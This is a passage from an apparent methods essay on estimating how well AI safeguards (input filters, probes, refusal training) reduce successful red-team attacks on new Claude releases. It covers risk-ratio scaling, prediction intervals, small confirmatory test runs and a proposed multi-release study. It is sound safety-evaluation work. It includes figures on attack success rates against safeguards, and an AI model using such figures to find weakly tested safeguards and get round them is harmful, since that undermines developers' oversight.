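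Anthropic's direct test of both arms on Opus 5 gives 0.38 ± 0.10. The direct test would have needed about 2.5 times as many attempts in each arm to match the precision of scaling. So scaling uses half the runs on the new release and has a smaller standard error, if attempts are independent and the risk ratio is the same on both models. The formula leaves out any error from a change in that ratio, and past releases are the only evidence of how large such changes tend to be.

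### Prediction intervals from past releases

One way to use past releases is to treat each one's risk ratio as a random draw and ask where the next is likely to fall. Logarithms suit this because they put a halving and a doubling at equal distances from no change. Suppose the logs of $K$ past ratios have mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and come from a normal distribution. A 95% prediction interval for the next ratio is then

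$$\exp\!\left(m\pm t_{K-1}\,s\sqrt{1+\tfrac1K}\right),$$

where $t_{K-1}$ is the multiplier from Student's t distribution. With four releases it is 3.18, compared with 1.96 for a very large number, because four values give only a rough idea of the spread.

The next table applies this to Anthropic's results with and without safeguards, measured by attempts. The coding and computer-use rows cover Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 with thinking on.

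| Test | Models | Observed risk ratios | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 | 0.29 to 0.91 | 0.06 to 2.8 |
| Computer use | 4 | 0.46 to 0.72 | 0.30 to 1.2 |
| Browser, November 2025, improved safeguards | 4 | 0.14 to 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Browser, 2026, safeguards deployed at the time | 5 | 0.02 to 0.47 | 0.002 to 10 |

The November 2025 interval is narrow enough to use. If the next model failed in 10% of attempts without safeguards, the developer would expect it to fail in 0.9% to 3% with them. The coding interval is close to useless. For a model that fails in 0.5% of attempts without safeguards, it gives a failure rate with safeguards anywhere from 0.03% to 1.4%. A developer who is sure that its probes never cause failures can cap the ratio at 1, but the remaining interval still covers a sixteenfold range.

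Most of the interval's width in the coding row comes from Mythos 5. The other three ratios alone give a narrow interval of 0.23 to 0.39, far below the 0.91 measured on Mythos 5. A run of similar ratios is therefore weak evidence that the next one will be similar.

The precision of an interval can be stated as the size of the direct test that would match it. A protected run with $n$ successful attacks measures the failure rate with a relative error of roughly $1/\sqrt n$. Scaling from the four coding results is about as informative as a protected run with three successful attacks, and scaling from the November 2025 browser results is about as informative as one with 27. On Opus 5, getting three successes would take around 1,700 coding attempts, which would cost at most $1,400 at the prices above.

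These calculations treat the four models as independent draws, even though the models are closely related and their developer probably trained their probes in similar ways. They also ignore the order of releases, although a filter might let through a larger share of attacks as it ages. With only four values, the true standard deviation behind the coding ratios could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.

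Measurement error also widens the intervals. Sonnet 5's coding ratio depends on only 7 successful attacks in the protected arm. Removing the spread expected from sampling error, again treating attempts as independent, still leaves a coding interval of about 0.07 to 2.3. In the computer-use test, however, the four ratios differ by no more than chance would produce, so the true ratio there may hardly have varied.

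Not every published result fits this method. In the browser test of auto mode with thinking on, no attack succeeded against three of the four models, and zero has no logarithm. VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 in computer use give a ratio of 0.73, which shouldn't be used in the same calculation as the 0.72 for Opus 4.8 because the first is based on scenarios and the second on attempts.

Parikh and colleagues describe a more flexible alternative, hierarchical Bayesian meta-analysis. Applied to log risk ratios, it would assume that release $k$ has a true value $\theta_k$, which the test measures with some error, and that

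$$\theta_k\sim\mathcal N(\alpha+\beta k,\ \sigma^2).$$

Here $\beta$ allows for steady drift and $\sigma$ for irregular changes between releases. Applied directly to effects, the same model can forecast a new release's effect before anyone has tested it, which neither of their own designs can do. But the forecast depends on assumptions about how effects drift. They recommend this approach to people who have good reasons for such assumptions but no anchor data from the target date. With four releases, the assumptions would largely determine the forecast.

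### Combining a prediction with a small test

A developer can check the scaled figure without paying for a full test. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, address a similar problem: teams often have a cheap AI judge score a system's answers because the measure they care about, such as an expert's verdict, is expensive. They use a small set of answers that have both to fit a curve that converts the judge's scores into the expensive measure. For every new system, they collect a few more expensive labels and test whether the converted scores are right on average. If so, the team keeps the curve. Otherwise it refits the curve or declines to report an absolute score.

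A test of this method used 4,961 prompts and five versions of a chatbot, with a stronger model supplying the expensive labels. The curve fitted to the basic version also worked for a clone, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. It failed on a deliberately unhelpful version, where the converted scores overestimated the quality of the answers by 0.31 on average, and the check detected the failure. With expensive labels for 5% of the answers, the method ranked 99% of pairs of versions correctly at about a fourteenth of the cost.

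The old risk ratio can play the part of the curve, with a short protected run as the check:

1. Before testing, write down the risk ratio, its prediction interval, the highest acceptable protected rate and the rule for combining results.
2. Run the new release without the safeguard and calculate the predicted protected rate.
3. Run a small protected sample, large enough to reveal an error that would change the decision.
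4. If the sample is compatible with the prediction, combine the two. If it isn't, discard the prediction and run the full protected test.
5. Add the new risk ratio to the record, whatever it is.

Fixing the ratio in advance matters because there is usually more than one to choose from. In Anthropic's coding results for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the ratio ranges from 0.17 to 0.30, depending on the model and whether thinking was on. Someone who chose the ratio after seeing the protected sample could make scaling look much better than it is.

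The sample has to be large enough to reveal a wrong prediction. In the example of the developer whose filter left 30% of failures on the old model, the new release fails in 6% of attempts without the filter, so the predicted rate with it is 1.8%. Suppose the developer won't accept a rate above 4%. It could run 500 attempts with the filter on and order a full test if the model fails in 15 or more. The chance of ordering a full test is about 4% if the prediction is right and about 90% if the true rate is 4%. A sample of 50 would nearly always "pass" because it would contain too few failures to show that the prediction was wrong.

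Those figures assume independent attempts, so the developer should spread the 500 over as many scenarios as possible. Rarer failures also need a larger sample. With a prediction of 0.17%, as for Opus 5, and a limit of 0.5%, a similar check takes about 2,400 attempts, nearly a third of Anthropic's full protected run. At the prices above, stopping there saves about $300 to $4,600. For an automated test, the smaller sample seems useful only for having an answer on release day while the remaining attempts finish.

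If the sample passes, the developer can combine its estimate with the prediction, weighting each by the inverse of its squared relative error. Parikh and colleagues mention this kind of weighting as a compromise between their two designs when the estimates are similar. For example, if 11 of the 500 attempts succeed, the sample's estimate is 2.2%, with a relative error of 30%. If past releases suggest that the prediction also has a relative error of about 30%, the two get equal weight and the combined estimate is 2.0%, with a relative error of about 21%.

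The prediction's error has to include the variation between releases. If the developer counted only sampling error, the prediction of 1.8% might have a relative error of 11%. It would then get nearly 90% of the weight, and the new evidence would barely change the combined estimate. Combining the estimates only when they agree also makes the final interval slightly too narrow, because it excludes the cases in which they differed most.

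The full protected test is needed from the start when the anchor arms give different temporal ratios. It is also needed when the unprotected rate is far outside the range of earlier releases, because even a ratio that has been steady so far hasn't been tested there. A new attack method also requires the full test, given how far Sonnet 5's ratio moved when the attacker improved.

A changed safeguard should also trigger the test, even if the change sounds like an improvement. Anthropic made Fable 5.1's classifiers stricter and was still working to reduce their false positives, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong review of the models' system card. Reducing false positives may let some attacks through, and nobody can work out the net effect on the risk ratio from the old figures.

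### A study that could settle the dispute

The published results can't show how reliable scaling is in general, because they cover a handful of models from one company and mostly one kind of safeguard. A better study would run both arms on many successive releases. Reynolds lists what can justify extending a result to new cases: sampling the new cases directly, deliberately varying what might matter, background knowledge, and replication on new system lineages or in new periods. The study could use all of these.

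A developer that still has its old models could test a dozen of them in four conditions: a helpful-only version, the finished model alone, the finished model with an input filter, and the finished model with a probe. The finished model alone is the protected arm for refusal training and the unprotected arm for the filter and the probe, so four conditions measure the effects of three safeguards. The developer would use the same filter on every model but refit the probe for each one by a fixed procedure. It could also run an old probe unchanged to see how much refitting matters.

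Evaluators would test every condition with two sets of attacks. One would be a fixed list, written without reference to any of the models. The other would come from a new search against each release in each condition, so that attackers could adapt to both the safeguard and the model. If scaling predicts the results for the fixed list but not for the new searches, it is useful for checking old weaknesses but not for estimating what a determined attacker can do.

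With 8,000 attempts per condition and attack set, this comes to 768,000 attempts, or between about $38,000 and $630,000 at the prices above, plus the cost of the searches. Making 20 attempts at each of 400 scenarios would be better than making 200 at each of 40, because failures cluster by scenario.

The analysis would take the releases in order and predict each one's protected rate from earlier results, keeping its own protected result hidden. It would compare assuming a constant risk ratio with four alternatives: assuming the old effect is unchanged, assuming a constant odds ratio, using another safeguard as the anchor, and directly sampling 500 protected attempts. For each method, it should measure the average error, how often the method would have led to the wrong release decision, and how often the prediction intervals contained the measured rate.

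The prediction's accuracy depends mainly on the standard deviation of the log risk ratio across releases, after allowing for sampling error. If it is about 0.1, a prediction from a dozen releases is accurate to within roughly 25% and about as precise as a protected run with 90 successful attacks. If it is about 0.5, the prediction can be wrong by a factor of three and is about as precise as a run with four successful attacks. A dozen releases are enough to tell these two cases apart, but not to distinguish 0.3 from 0.4.

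Results from twelve Claude models would still apply mainly to the next Claude model. Outsiders could repeat the filter part of the study on families of open models, which anyone can run with and without a filter. Developers could also register predictions for each future release before testing it. A dozen new tests would take about nine months at the rate Anthropic launched models in 2026.
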